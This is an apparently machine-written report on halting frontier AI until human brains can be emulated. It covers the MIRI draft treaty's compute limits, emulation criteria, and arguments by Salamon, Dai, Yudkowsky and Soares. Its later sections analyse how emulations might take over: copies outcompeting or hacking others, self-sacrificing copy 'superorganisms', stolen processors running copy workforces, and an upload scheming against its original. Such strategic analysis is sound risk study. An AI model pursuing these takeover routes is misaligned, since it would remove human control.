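# Brain emulation as the goal of a global pause on frontier AI

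## Brain emulation, moratoriums and the plan that joins them

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain's structure in fine detail and building a computer model that works the way the brain does. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. A moratorium on AI would be a long, internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. A few people who expect AI much smarter than humans to escape human control want to combine the two. Governments would stop work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and scientists would use the time to emulate human brains, so that the first minds more capable than ours would descend from humans.

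Supporters of the plan want to hold back engineered AI, which people build by machine learning or by design, like the large language models behind today's chatbots. An emulation would also be software running on chips, but its makers would copy its design from a living brain.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old games console reproduces the workings of its processor and memory, so the old games can run on it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the idea to brains and distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causal workings behind them, at some chosen level of detail.

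They also define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. A system has a state x that changes in steps, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model of that system has its own state X, dynamics F and output rule G. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model with the wrong F can therefore count as a simulation if someone tunes G to make the outputs match, but it can't count as an emulation.

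Brains probably fail the strict version of this because they are probably chaotic (even three connected neurons can be), so small initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might well have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. So a chatbot that imitates a person, however convincingly,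 would not count as a human-derived mind under the plan.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. The model must:

- cover nearly all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, the complete map of the neurons and the synapses that join them;
- include the brain's different cell types;
- treat each neuron as at least a point that adds up its inputs and fires;
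- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking, which is a matter of milliseconds.

The minimum for "nearly all" is 90% of neurons in the written report, but 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website of Zanichelli and colleagues. A model that meets either minimum is only a candidate, and how faithfully it predicts what the real brain does is measured separately.

The website's list also has no condition for learning. Learning depends on update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to weeks. A model without them could apparently meet every item on the list and remain frozen as it was at the moment of the scan. Such an emulation would be of little use as a colleague or researcher, and most versions of the plan need emulations that can do years of intellectual work.

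Zanichelli and colleagues give neuron counts of about 300 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 140,000 for an adult fruit fly, 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the worm and the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. Under this hypothesis, a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part responds would be enough, and intelligence would emerge in the model as it does in the brain. They concede that some understanding of function is necessary in practice, if only to tell which data matter. The hypothesis also assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a cut-off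 below which fine detail doesn't affect the larger behaviour, just as a programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a chip. If brains have no such cut-off, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most attendees at the Oxford workshop guessed that the cut-off lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells.

### Generic and personal emulations

"Emulating a human brain" can mean two things, which Sandberg and Bostrom list as successive levels of success. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of normal human behaviour and learning but need not resemble anybody in particular. At the next level, an individual emulation must keep most of one particular person's memories and skills, and its activity must be closer to that of the person's brain than to that of any other. This report calls these generic and personal emulations.

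Sandberg and Bostrom place three further questions above both levels and mostly set them aside: whether the emulation could fill the person's social role, whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be the person or merely a copy. The popular term "mind uploading" tends to conflate all of these.

The plan for a moratorium may not need answers to those last questions, but the kind of emulation the builders aim for does matter. A personal emulation would come with a known character, so its builders could choose someone whom others already trust. A generic one would be built like a human brain but have no personal history. But a personal emulation may be harder to make. John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought a model would need at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to an individual brain. Other participants thought it would also need the electrical properties of cell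 membranes.

### What a moratorium would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) specifies what a pause would stop, which calls for a pause often leave vague. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. It contains a full model treaty, here called the MIRI draft agreement, which is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely.

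The treaty works mainly by limiting computation. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, whereas anyone with access to the chips can estimate the FLOP. They measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic.

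| Activity | Limit | Rule in the MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training between the monitored threshold and the bans | above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report; approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Smaller training runs | below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
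| Owning a cluster of AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The top limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Companies could keep running those models, and a technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

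The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half of their maximum speed, do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so cheating would be possible in principle but very slow. Sixteen of the chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach the limit by accident.

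Limiting computation is not enough, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips and ways of training outside monitored facilities. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that the treaty would fail without these restrictions.

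The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its initial Executive Council, which acts only when all of its members agree. A technical body under the council would track chips from the factory onwards and adjust the thresholds. The coalition would first impose sanctions on a state that pressed on, and members could escalate to sabotage or military strikes on data centres as a last resort. The agreement has no expiry date, although a party may leave on twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades".

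They describe their numbers as best guesses and say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt concern progress in AI safety and governance, and they don't present the treaty as a means to emulation.

### The plan as a chain of claims

The link between a halt and emulation comes from elsewhere in the same institute. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI considered alignment research, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, very unlikely to succeed in time.

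Emulation appears only in the notes to that update, in two versions. In one, Nate Soares of MIRI proposes that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and pursue whole brain emulation or the enhancement of human cognition instead. Emulation would replace engineered AI, at least for a good while. According to the note, a regulator would struggle to tell when engineered AI had become safe enough to resume, whereas emulation has far lower risks and much clearer criteria for success. In the other version, emulation prepares the way for engineered AI. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that humans shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and that people should first become smarter, for example by uploading.

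Two notes are thin support for a programme of this size, and the treaty came nearly two years later from other people at MIRI. Anyone who wants to assess the plan has to assemble it from parts. Put together, it makes five claims:

1. Nobody can make engineered AI safe in the time available.
2. Governments can agree to a halt.
3. The halt can last until emulation works.
4. The rules of the halt leave emulation research possible.
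5. Emulations would then make the future safer than engineered AI would.

The plan fails if any one of these is false, though not always in the same way. If engineered AI can be made safe in time, the plan is unnecessary. If a halt holds but emulation never arrives, the halt may still have been worth having for other reasons. Long chains are also weaker than they feel. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain only about one in three. (The 80% is purely for illustration.)

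All five claims are open to dispute. One reader replied to MIRI that researchers could plausibly solve alignment within ten years, since perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever worked on the problem with original ideas. MIRI itself thought its efforts to influence government policy were very unlikely to succeed, though more likely to work than any other plan it knew of.

The sharpest disagreement is over timing. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports the view that emulation, if it comes at all, will probably come in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both. Respondents who doubted that it would come soon cited the record of past projects, among other reasons. Respondents also noted that AI could speed up emulation, so a successful halt to AI development might lengthen the wait it is supposed to cover. On the EA Forum, a commenter on the MIRI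 update wanted AI paused and heavily regulated but thought uploading was "many decades away" and a poor bet. People can therefore support a moratorium without making emulation its goal.

Writers less often discuss whether the rules would allow emulation. Scher and colleagues list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields that the coalition might later restrict if work in them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

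The claim that emulations would be safer is intuitive but has no direct evidence behind it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a thought experiment set in the late 2030s, after engineered AI has caused a series of catastrophes. A laboratory has emulated the nervous systems of flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is preparing to try a human brain. Some people in the story feel reassured because humanity has mostly avoided catastrophe in aligning human brains with human values, and they expect the same of software modelled on those brains. But that record comes from people with ordinary bodies and lifespans, living among others of roughly equal power, and an emulation that somebody could copy or speed up would not be in that position.

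## The case for halting AI until human minds can be emulated

The idea of building emulations before engineered AI predates the idea of a global halt to make time for them. Neither was part of MIRI's original purpose. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI, he came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

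### From winning a race to stopping it

Anna Salamon made an early argument for developing brain emulation before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. She made it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. The transcript has no date, but Salamon recommends Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, so she gave the talk in 2008 or later.

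She didn't expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones, so sooner or later they would either build it or somehow stop the research for good. She thought that passing through that stage would probably make a good outcome more likely.

One of her reasons was that emulations could gain time for safety work. She noted that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first, and owned enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a living brain, the emulations could do four thousand years of safety work before the rival caught up. Emulations would also speed up whenever computers did, so from their point of view computers would stop getting faster, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they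 were experimenting with.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation depends on hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also helps people build brain-like AI. Her scenario also doesn't include a halt. The leader uses its lead to work on safety, but the rival still catches up after four calendar years, however much time the emulations experience.

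Wei Dai (2011) added the idea of delaying AI in *some thoughts on singularity strategies*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai suggested investing in ways to produce more geniuses, mainly cloning and embryo selection, while "attempting to delay all significant AI efforts" until those children had grown up to be researchers. Dai listed emulating minds and then enhancing them as one of several alternatives.

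Dai's argument rests on two thresholds of intelligence: one that people must reach to build a superintelligence at all, and one below which they have practically no chance of building an AI that is friendly to humans. Humans seem just about smart enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the threshold for a friendly one were in the same place. Dai also assumed that the risk of accidentally building a dangerous AI first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because people of low ability can't build one and people of very high ability avoid the mistake.

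A reader objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. Humans invented windmills and later space shuttles, and the reader suggested that a less intelligent species might have done the same, only more slowly. Dai replied that the argument assumed a limited time, a century at most. But a moratorium is meant to provide time, and if one lasted for many generations, ordinary researchers might learn enough to align AI by themselves. The plan would then depend less on emulations.

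Yudkowsky at first disagreed with Dai's order. In an earlier paper, which Dai quoted in a comment under the post, he wrote that he would be hard to persuade to slow his work on friendly AI and wait for enhanced humans. If building a 747 is naturally easier than inflating a bird to that size, he argued, "then the wait could be fatal." He allowed that he might switch jobs if someone found a way to enhance people that was easier and safer than AI. When a reader also doubted that enhancement would be fast enough, Dai answered that friendly AI must be at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, but the difficulty of making smarter humans need not depend on either, so enhancement could arrive in time even if friendly AI could not.

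A weaker principle, that humanity should not accelerate engineered AI, also had support on the forum. A participant in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* endorsed it as part of differential technological progress, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a possible exemption only for biology. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty. It changed its mind partly because its own research had largely failed, and partly because the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. MIRI's January 2024 update, with its two notes on emulation, followed.

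Dai had reservations about MIRI's shift to this position. In a comment on the update, Dai recalled arguing for it in 2011, when MIRI seemed overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and said that MIRI now seemed overconfident about how hard alignment was. Dai still thought the danger more than justified something like a pause. Dai estimated about a 50% chance of disaster from failed alignment and, if alignment succeeds, still about a 50% chance of disaster, for a total of about 75%. Disaster here includes losing most of the future's potential value, not only extinction. So someone can support a halt without sharing MIRI's certainty that present-day researchers will fail.

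### Why present-day researchers might not be enough

The argument for the plan begins with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that alignment is solvable in principle, but that people today can't tell whether they have solved it. They explain this most fully in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its page *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly believed they had learned to make gold. Knowing how to make gold should feel different from merely thinking you know, but the alchemists weren't good enough at chemistry to notice the difference.

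In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment researchers can rely on this, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave nobody alive to learn from the failure. They also wouldn't hand the problem to an AI, because it would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and researchers who can't judge their own proposals couldn't judge the AI's either.

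They would rather have people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Their example of getting a hard problem right early is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed the effect.

A reader of MIRI's update drew a different lesson from the same history. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity before Einstein, but they never took the last step because they were committed to absolute rest. On this reading, alignment may need people with different assumptions more than people with greater intelligence, and the handful of people who have worked on it directly have not tried many assumptions. The failures so far may therefore be weak evidence about what unenhanced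 humans can do.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their premise supports enhancement better than emulation. A faithful emulation of a researcher is no wiser than the researcher. It can be copied and run faster, but if even the best people fool themselves, a thousandfold speed-up may just produce the wrong answer sooner. Anyone who thinks a safe AI slightly better than human experts couldn't solve alignment also needs a reason to expect that emulated experts could.

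Salamon suggested two ways emulations might do better. First, their makers could restart a person from the same saved state many times, test how that person behaves, and give them a narrow role in a larger system designed to catch errors. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this. Second, emulations could improve their own brains, although she warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". The plan therefore needs more than faithful copying, unless ordinary experts could solve alignment with enough time.

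### Human values and clear tests

The next premise is that an emulation starts out with human values. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the smartest people share the basic social motives of everyone else. They are writing about enhanced biological humans, but a faithful emulation would inherit the same motives from the copied brain. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that near-perfect alignment between a weaker mind and a stronger one is possible in at least some cases. If you scanned your own brain and ran the copy faster than your brain runs, it would be more capable than you but want nearly the same things. The post concedes that the copy might scheme against you if, for example, you forced it to work constantly.

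The proof covers the moment of copying but gives little information about what happens after long periods of very fast thought. But supporters of the plan only need emulations to be a better starting point than engineered AI. Dai made a modest version of this claim, arguing that if an attempt to amplify human intelligence ended in disaster, human values would still be more likely to have some influence on what came afterwards.

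Any halt that is meant to end needs somebody to decide when. In October 2023, Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that without a mature science of AI, it is extremely hard to build a bureaucracy that can tell real solutions from fake ones. People working in AI once hoped to develop a theory of how thinking works, but few modern engineers still have that ambition. They mostly build enormous networks and train them on huge amounts of data.

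If a company asked twenty years into a moratorium for permission to train a superintelligence that it called safe, an inspector could count the company's chips, estimate the FLOP, and watch the system behave well in tests. She would also need to know whether it would still behave well once it was far more capable than she is, but nobody has a way to measure that. Experts would disagree, the company's own experts would sound confident, and she would have no good way to decide between them.

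With emulation, she could compare the product to a real brain. Scientists can record what a living brain does and check how well the model predicts it. They can also count the neurons the model covers and check its wiring against the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues set conditions of this kind for a minimal brain emulation, although a model that meets them is only a candidate. In a note in MIRI's update, Soares calls the problem one of "bureaucratic legibility", meaning roughly how easily officials can see whether someone has met a condition. He thinks emulation largely avoids the problem because its success criteria are much clearer and its risks far lower.

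These advantages are separate, and the argument needs both. With clear criteria, the inspector could establish that the model on the company's servers is a good copy of a human, but not whether it is safe to make ten thousand copies and run them at a hundred times normal speed. If she also had to judge that, she would again have to predict how a powerful mind will behave in circumstances that no one has observed. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for emulations that run at about human speed, in small numbers and under supervision, and it gets weaker as they become more powerful.

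### What the emulations would be for

Supporters of the plan give emulations three different jobs, and don't always say which they have in mind.

The emulations' job is most often alignment research, as in the version of the plan that Soares and Yudkowsky share. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The dialogue's organizer presents running alignment researchers faster, as uploads, as a third option besides slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive. He compares this to OpenAI's Superalignment proposal to build an automated alignment scientist, but thinks an emulated human would plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.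 Emulations used this way are a temporary measure, because people can lift the moratorium and build engineered AI once the emulations have solved alignment.

Others want the emulations themselves to be the first transformative minds. Soares proposes this as his alternative to engineered AI, and he thinks it could bring many of the near-term benefits of aligned AI. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* goes further, suggesting that a group of emulations could improve themselves together, sharing new hardware as it arrived so that no member gained a decisive advantage. He suggests that coordination would get easier as they became more capable and rational. Nobody would need to align an engineered AI first, but the emulations would have to keep their human values while they rewrote themselves. Researchers working at ordinary human ability would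 not face that problem. Another participant in the thread preferred gene editing because enhanced people can't make a million copies of themselves in a few hours.

Emulations might also help guard the moratorium. Even *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes the research, concedes that a true emulation could raise its own intelligence and then "somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone." Supporters have worked out this role in less detail than the others. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, makes a milder claim about enhanced humans. It says that people who couldn't solve alignment might still design better treaties, professional rules and social norms. If they also made science and medicine advance quickly, there would be less reason to rush toward superhuman AI. Salamon hoped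 that digital minds, being potentially immortal and having already lived through a radical technological change, would take the long view and treat further risks seriously.

Someone would have to enforce the ban on engineered AI even after emulation worked. In a comment on *A world of competing human emulations*, a reader imagines one government or company that uses only uploaded humans and a competitor that is willing to design minds from scratch. The competitor might give its minds a working memory of a million items, where humans have about seven. The uploads would then face the same pressure that humans face now. So a moratorium that ended with the first successful emulation would not secure a future for human-derived minds. The ban would have to continue until someone had solved alignment, or permanently if emulations were meant to replace engineered AI.

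### Forecasts and the case for starting early

Yudkowsky opened a market on Manifold, a forecasting site where users bet on the answers to questions, on what the reason would be if AGI had an okay outcome. In January 2024 the leading answer was that humanity coordinates worldwide to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway" out of its fragile state. This is very close to the proposal to halt AI until human minds can be emulated.

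I think this is weak support for the plan, and most forecasters would probably agree. The answer combines uploading with every other form of enhancement, so we can't tell how much of the support was for emulation. The market also assumes a good outcome and covers only the reason for it, so the leading answer can still be one that traders think is unlikely to happen.

Forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave mind uploading a 1% chance of happening before AGI. A reader of MIRI's update found the two forecasts grim when taken together. But the 1% covers all the futures in which AI development continues, and supporters of a halt agree that AGI would come first in those, so it is not really a forecast of how the plan would go. Supporters would want to know the probability of emulation given a moratorium of thirty or fifty years, which neither question covered.

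The same reader argued for building the field now, because training scientists and constructing equipment would use up much of a short or fragile pause. If this preparation took five years, for example, a ten-year pause would lose half its value for emulation, and a fifty-year pause only a tenth. If the pause were indefinite, advocates could put all their effort into securing it first, since there would be time afterwards to build a field from nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work in the field today, so the preparation would be substantial.

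The argument also applies to other uses of a pause. In the LessWrong thread on enhancement, a participant whose company works on gene editing said it would be unfortunate to get a pause when "no one has any game plan for what to do with that time."

AI has already sped up the conversion of raw brain images into wiring diagrams, and it could plausibly help with modelling before long. When the participants in the dialogue on Dalrymple's plan discussed which work to do first, they expected AI to help least with building equipment, running experiments and working out what a failed model is missing. If they are right, that work should start early, because later AI tools won't make up the lost time.

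The problem with preparing early, as Salamon's worry about shared inputs suggests, is that before a halt, AI developers can use whatever emulation researchers learn about the brain. The case against emulation research holds that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would be quite bad, since partial results would advance AI without producing an emulation. During an effective halt, the law would at least forbid developers to use those results for frontier training, which favours waiting. So the case for starting early seems good for work that teaches AI developers little, but doubtful for research into how brains learn, even though emulations need both.

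### Biology first

Since 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares have put biological enhancement ahead of emulation. On one page of the supplement to their book, they write that human enhancement is the strategy they currently think "holds the most promise" after a shutdown. They base their hopes on conversations with biotech researchers and write of a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses". Another page, for researchers and funders, has reading lists on germline genetic engineering, which changes traits that children inherit, and on enhancing adults by gene editing or brain-computer interfaces. Neither page mentions emulation. The emphasis has changed since their 2024 notes, where their example of cognitive enhancement was uploading.

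tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, reads Yudkowsky similarly. (HIA is human intelligence amplification.) On this reading Yudkowsky regards amplification as a main way out, or the main one, once people have delayed AGI for some time, and hopes mostly that very smart people will solve alignment. tsvibt also gives a short general argument. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be odd if the present level happened to be the best possible one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. Someone could reply that smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. A moratorium answers part of that reply, if it holds, but the argument gives no reason to prefer emulation to any other route.

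Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why emulation has dropped out. The gene-editing entrepreneur in the LessWrong thread offers one possible reason, that genetic enhancement looks closer. He thinks researchers have nearly all the tools they need for it but still lack a reliable way to turn edited cells into sperm, eggs or embryos. He estimates that they will be able to create exceptionally gifted children in about five to eight years, though the children would then need a couple of decades to grow up. He considers emulation much further off. Yudkowsky was less hopeful about genetic enhancement in 2023, when he told an interviewer that there would probably not be time for genetically engineered humans to help.

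Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced people to be only modestly smarter, with the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They would choose people who were visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and have them work inside well-designed institutions. They accept that others may reasonably fear a power grab. Such researchers would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. This approach suits alignment research much better than it suits emulations that become the first superintelligences, so here too the supplement differs from Soares's earlier suggestion that emulation could replace engineered AI.

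The halt still comes first. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares enhanced humans racing against AI to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology racing against the Model T. It argues that even a large group of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, and that an arms race would not allow them that time. It adds that people who dislike enhancement can still join in shutting down frontier AI development and argue later about whether to ban enhancement or subsidize it.

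## The case for a moratorium that ends some other way

Someone can want frontier AI halted for decades without being interested in emulation. The most detailed example is the MIRI draft agreement, in which Scher and colleagues discuss at length when a halt should end but give emulation no role.

### When the MIRI draft agreement would end

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open to debate, but suggest that the conditions might include:

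- an alignment field that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single AI project, monitored by the whole world, that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders could add conditions for ending the halt, such as ones on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want years to address these problems even if alignment is solved quickly. So the halt might continue even after a team of emulated researchers solved alignment.

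An appendix describes one hypothetical route from today's world to the full treaty and beyond. In the last two stages, the world works on the obstacles to safe superintelligence and then builds it, so the halt delays superintelligence without replacing it with an alternative.

The treaty, its commentary and its appendices never mention whole brain emulation, uploading or any plan to make people smarter. The closest they come is a reference to connectomics as a field the coalition might someday restrict. Scher and colleagues probably knew of emulation, since they thank Soares for feedback and he had proposed it as an alternative to engineered AI less than two years earlier. They probably left it out because a halt needs a wide coalition, and its members don't have to agree on what comes afterwards. Scher and colleagues point out that people could support the treaty without worrying about misaligned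 AI at all.

Because of this omission, the coalition would have no duty to fund emulation research, protect it, or treat its success as a reason to lift any restrictions. Supporters of emulation would have to get such terms added by amendment, which would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. They could ask for one when the parties met to review the treaty every three years.

Soares's worry about officials who can't tell real solutions from fake ones applies to these conditions too. During the halt, researchers could build a track record only on models the treaty allows, but Scher and colleagues themselves expect the much harder alignment problems to appear only in far more capable systems, where a failure could be fatal. A good record on weak models might therefore be poor evidence about strong ones, and an expert consensus could be wrong for the same reason. The monitored project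 might help if it made its systems more capable in small steps and stopped to check after each one, but it would still eventually have to take a step that nobody had tested.

Scher and colleagues also admit that the halt could end before anyone meets the conditions. Leaders who suspected a secret project might decide it was safer to cancel the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

### Waiting for better philosophy, or for consent

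Some people would wait for something other than a technical solution. In an online debate about a plan to prevent extinction by building uploads, one participant proposed pausing AI until people have clearly solved metaphilosophy, roughly the question of what philosophical problems are and how to make progress on them. People would then build an AI assistant extremely good at philosophy and use it to finish the work on alignment.

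The participant reasoned that plans for alignment tend to rest on philosophical assumptions. For example, a designer may have to assume either that a person's vague and conflicting values have one correct completion or that they don't. Professional philosophers disagree widely about such questions and seem unlikely to settle them soon. If a superintelligence acted on a wrong answer, it could waste enormous resources or do terrible things with them. The participant therefore wanted a pause of at least several decades, and probably wanted people to enhance human intelligence before building the assistant.

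This participant found uploading a few carefully chosen people somewhat acceptable but a lot scarier than the assistant, because power might corrupt them. Choosing them would also be politically difficult. Selecting for philosophical skill would produce a group with a much higher share of atheists than the general population, and many people would object that the uploads didn't represent them.

The defender of uploading replied that uploads wouldn't need to know straight away what they ought to want. Many people today don't know either, and the uploads would have plenty of time to work it out once the immediate danger had passed. He admitted that there was no guarantee everyone else would be uploaded, and said that if he were in the first batch, he would probably put many people from his own intellectual community in the second. That answer makes the worry about who gets chosen seem reasonable.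 He liked the idea of a long pause with enhancement, but doubted that governments could maintain one as computing got cheaper.

A solution to metaphilosophy is even harder to verify than a good record in alignment. Nobody knows what a solution would look like, so officials would be unlikely to recognize one, and a pause that required it might never end.

In a separate forum exchange, a participant argued that the pause should be indefinite, or should at least last until there is a global consensus to proceed and people have democratically accepted the remaining risk. Officials can count votes much more easily than they can judge a proof of alignment, but voters would still depend on experts to estimate the risk. Someone content with an indefinite pause also has less use for emulation, since one of its main attractions was that it gave the pause a clear end.

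### What a well-meaning emulation could do

Both participants in that exchange ranked a moratorium first, mind uploads second, and superintelligence made by machine learning last, but they disagreed about how far apart the options were. One thought uploads were significantly more likely to be safe than machine-learned superintelligence, because uploads would presumably think and act much more like biological humans. This participant suggested funding uploading research while also campaigning for a moratorium. The other, who wanted an indefinite pause, agreed that uploads would probably be safer, but not safe enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, and thought that uploads arriving before superintelligence might give the world only a few more years.

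The objection applies even if the nicest person is uploaded. After living through millions of years at superhuman ability, the upload might destroy everyone by accident, for example in a physics experiment that goes wrong. It might also sincerely conclude that everyone would be better off merged into a single mind, or lose patience with people who, from its point of view, spoke one word a week.

Saying a word takes about 0.4 seconds at an ordinary talking speed. For that to feel like a week, the upload would have to run about 1.5 million times faster than a brain, so it would experience about 1.5 million years in every calendar year. Even a tiny yearly risk adds up over that long. If the chance of a catastrophic mistake is e in each subjective year, the chance of avoiding one for N years is (1 − e)^N, or approximately exp(−eN). To have a 90% chance of avoiding one for a million subjective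 years, the upload would need to keep e below about one in ten million. No human institution has a record long enough to show that it can keep its risk that low.

The supporter of uploading answered that e wouldn't stay constant. A vastly more intelligent and rational mind would be better at assessing risks and at moral reflection, so it could make such mistakes very rare. People could also upload and enhance several minds with different values, so that no single outlook took over. If even this had little chance of success, the supporter added, then alignment seemed hopeless too, and a temporary pause would only delay disaster. The other participant agreed, and said this was why the pause should be indefinite.

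So they were really disagreeing about whether an upload would become careful faster than it became powerful, and nobody has evidence about that. But the objection depends heavily on speed. An emulation that runs at human speed for fifty years has only fifty years to make mistakes, and a thousand of them have fifty thousand years between them. The objection is therefore strong against making emulations the first superintelligences, but fairly weak against a supervised team of emulated researchers, as long as somebody can keep the team from being sped up.

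Copying would give emulations power even at ordinary speeds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that is willing to shut down when its task is finished frees hardware for a more useful copy, so a group whose members all accept this can get more work out of its computers than one whose members insist on staying alive. Shulman thinks these capable, well-coordinated groups could increase the risk that human values lose out, although they might also make it easier to solve problems that need global cooperation.

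Salamon also warned that copies of a single upload might take over, either by outcompeting everyone else economically or by hacking. An authoritarian ruler could save a loyal emulation and restart it from the saved copy whenever its loyalties began to drift. She thought competition might also lead people to lose things they value, if the skills for a job could be engineered without the rest of the personality that usually comes with them. In each case, the person who was scanned could have been decent.

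Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connect the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe to them if owners can keep control of their processors, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. A thief who copied one skilled emulation and hijacked enough machines could run a whole workforce of copies. They think that publishing emulation research openly would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software because they see some reason to expect that security is achievable.

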